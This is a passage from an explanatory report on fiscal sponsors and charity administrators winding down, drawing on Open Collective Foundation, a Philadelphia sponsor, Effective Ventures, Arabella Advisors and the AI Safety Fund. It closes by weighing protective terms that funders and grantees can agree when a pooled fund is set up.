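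The foundation and the software company also hindered each other. In mid-March the company told regular donors that it had paused their gifts. The foundation had not asked for this message and considered parts of it inaccurate, according to Strode's *Recurring Donors & Dissolution Update for Collectives* (2024). The company had also planned a tool that would let a group raise money through a new sponsor while spending its balance at the old one. Open Collective's *Fiscal Host Transition* explains that the company dropped the tool at the foundation's request, because the sponsorship agreement forbade groups to have two sponsors at once. That rule makes sense for a sponsor that expects to stay open, but during the closure it made leaving gradually harder for groups.

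The Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia stopped acting as a fiscal sponsor at the end of 2025, and 24 of its client groups lost a total of $426,081, according to WHYY's *'We have to save ourselves'*. A financial review found that the federation had not tracked how it distributed its clients' funds, so money belonging to groups with a surplus went to pay the bills of groups without one. The federation's chief executive blamed rapid growth, and also cited the failure of an online payment platform and grants that pay only after the work is done. One client, a youth job programme with a budget of roughly $800,000, closed for good after telling its teenage workers that it couldn't pay them.

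Effective Ventures has closed far more slowly. After settling with the FTX estate, it announced that its projects would become independent, which it expected to take one or two years. It said the events of the previous year had made the downsides of a shared structure much clearer. One was that the host's legal troubles restricted projects that had no part in them. *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information* reports that the head of Giving What We Can said the board had ordered a halt to the group's pledge drive.

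Projects left Effective Ventures one at a time. The Centre for the Governance of AI became independent in November 2024, the research group Forethought in February 2025 and the careers charity 80,000 Hours in March 2025, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). CEA had not yet left when it published its review of the year, *Building sustainable momentum*, which said that leaving had taken longer than planned. The British charity now expects to wind down "in 2026 or beyond", a year later than it had previously said, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026).

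The manor house in that headline is Wytham Abbey, which the charity bought in 2022 as an events venue. In the year to June 2025, the charity wrote £8.6 million off the building's value, about 71% of its income that year. The projects did not bear the loss, because the charity kept a restricted fund for each of them and held the building in a separate unrestricted fund.

The wind-down also moved the Long-Term Future Fund to CEA. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* announced that EA Funds had to leave Effective Ventures and chose to merge with CEA rather than become independent. CEA's limits on unusual grants later became one of Parikh's reasons for leaving. FTX's collapse was only one influence on these decisions, but it still affected grantees who had never taken FTX money.

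### The service firm is sold

Arabella Advisors was a for-profit firm that supplied the administrative staff for several large American charities, including the New Venture, Hopewell and Windward funds. The charities themselves held the money and sponsored the projects. In November 2025 Arabella closed, and those three funds financed a new company, Sunflower Services, to buy the part of the business that served them.

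Republicans in Congress held hearings about Arabella's ties to progressive causes, and Washington's attorney general investigated it before concluding that the allegations were unfounded, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Arabella Advisors Dissolves After Years of GOP-Led Investigations* (2025). In June 2025 the Gates Foundation ended a 16-year relationship in which Arabella had administered $450 million of its money. Some non-profits then began distancing themselves from Arabella to protect their standing with the foundation.

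Little seems to have changed for the sponsored projects. About 243 employees moved to the new company, and Sunflower Services (2025) promised that the work would "continue seamlessly". The company had an interest in saying so, but the promise is believable because the charities already held the money and the people who knew the files kept their jobs. Meridian had a similar division between the charity that held the AISF's money and the institute that employed the staff, but nobody bought the institute's team.

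The sale does create a new conflict of interest. Sunflower also serves other non-profits, which now depend on a company that three larger organisations own. If Sunflower is short of staff in a busy month, it may put its owners' work first.

### Terms to agree at the start

A coalition can write protections into its agreement with the administrator while everybody is still on good terms.

| Term | What it costs | Case it would have changed |
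|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | More bookkeeping, and no borrowing between projects | Federation of Neighborhood Centers |
| Money paid in advance | Funders lose leverage, and a failed project may keep unspent money | FTX Future Fund |
| A named successor, or a test for choosing one | Negotiation, and perhaps a slower transfer | AI Safety Fund |
| Consent to a transfer | Delay, and a chance that one party blocks it | AI Safety Fund |
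| A reserve for closing costs | Less money for research | Open Collective Foundation |
| Rules on applicants' data | Some applicants must apply again | AI Safety Fund |
| Preserved public records | A little staff time and hosting | FTX Future Fund and AI Safety Fund |

Separate accounting gives the most protection for its cost. A separate ledger for each project is usually enough if somebody checks it against the bank balance. A separate bank account adds protection when the ledger is wrong, as it evidently was in Philadelphia, but a sponsor with 600 small clients might find 600 bank accounts hard to manage. For one pool of $12 million, the extra account is clearly worth having.

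Whether funders pay the pool early and whether the pool pays grantees early are separate decisions. If a team receives all of a hypothetical one-year, $480,000 grant on the first day and disbands after three months, as much as $360,000 may be hard to recover. Quarterly payments would limit the unspent money to $120,000 at any time, but if the donor fails after three months, the team loses the remaining $360,000. A fund can limit both risks by promising a grant only after the funders' money has arrived, and then paying the team quarterly. Under this rule, the FTX Future Fund's grantees would have had fewer broken promises, but they would not have been protected from clawbacks.

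Naming a successor saves time, but the choice can go out of date. Giving What We Can's fund relied on two grantmakers, and both announced their closure in the same year. The agreement could instead set criteria, which would last longer. It could require the successor to be a charity whose directors no funder appoints and to be able to start paying grants within 60 days. The Frontier Model Forum would have failed the first criterion. If no organisation meets the criteria in time, a temporary holder could keep the money safe and pay existing grants without making new ones.

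Consent takes longer when more funders must give it. Suppose each of eight funders has an independent 90% chance of agreeing within a month. The chance that all eight agree is only 43%, but the chance that at least six do is 96%. Letting six of eight approve a transfer is much safer in an emergency than requiring unanimity. But if the funders are four companies and four philanthropists, the companies and two philanthropists could outvote the other two. A better rule for a mixed coalition would also require a majority of each group. The holder must keep the final say over grants, so the agreement should let funders object to a successor but not choose the grants.

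Grantees need a say as well, since a team that avoids company money may not want an industry association to take over its grant. The agreement could let such a team leave and be paid for work already done, though this would occasionally leave the fund with an unfinished project.

A closing reserve pays for the people who answer emails, settle bills and transfer files after income stops. It matters which fund holds the money. In June 2025 the British Effective Ventures charity met its reserves policy with £11.7 million of net current assets, about a year of operating costs, but nearly all of that was restricted. Its free reserves were £62,563, enough for roughly five days of its central support costs. It could continue because it charged its projects for that support, which a sponsor can't do once all its clients have left.

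A reserve for a fund the size of the AISF might be fairly small. Two employees at an assumed $12,000 a month each would cost $144,000 over six months, and another $100,000 for lawyers and an audit would bring the total to $244,000. That is 2% of $12 million, or about half the average second-round grant. The agreement should restrict the reserve to closing costs, because an administrator in trouble will otherwise be tempted to spend it on staying open.

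The Long-Term Future Fund handled applicants' data well. It asked applicants whether it could share their proposals with other funders, passed on only those it had permission to share, and promised to tell people where their applications had gone. Applicants who refused still got a decision from the old team. Asking permission matters more when the successor has ties to the companies under study, because a proposal may describe a weakness that the applicants hope to test. Meridian asked AISF applicants for permission to show their work to other philanthropists, but the calls for proposals did not mention a transfer to an industry body.

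Public records are more likely to survive when someone other than the administrator holds a copy. Open Collective's groups could still download their accounts after leaving the foundation, because the software company stored the records. The Transformative AI Fund will keep using EA Funds' public grants database. The Future Fund's website went offline, and the AISF's apparently did too. A fund could deposit a list of grants, its conflict-of-interest policy and the finished papers with a university library at very little cost.

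None of these terms would have kept the Long-Term Future Fund's managers in their jobs. A fund that depends on particular people could instead agree to pause new grants when they leave, until its donors decide what to do. The managers did much the same voluntarily, but made the decision themselves instead of leaving it to the donors.

A dissolved administrator can't keep its promises, and suing it would recover little. The successor should therefore have to sign the same terms before it receives any money, and grantees should have the right to enforce the terms that protect them.
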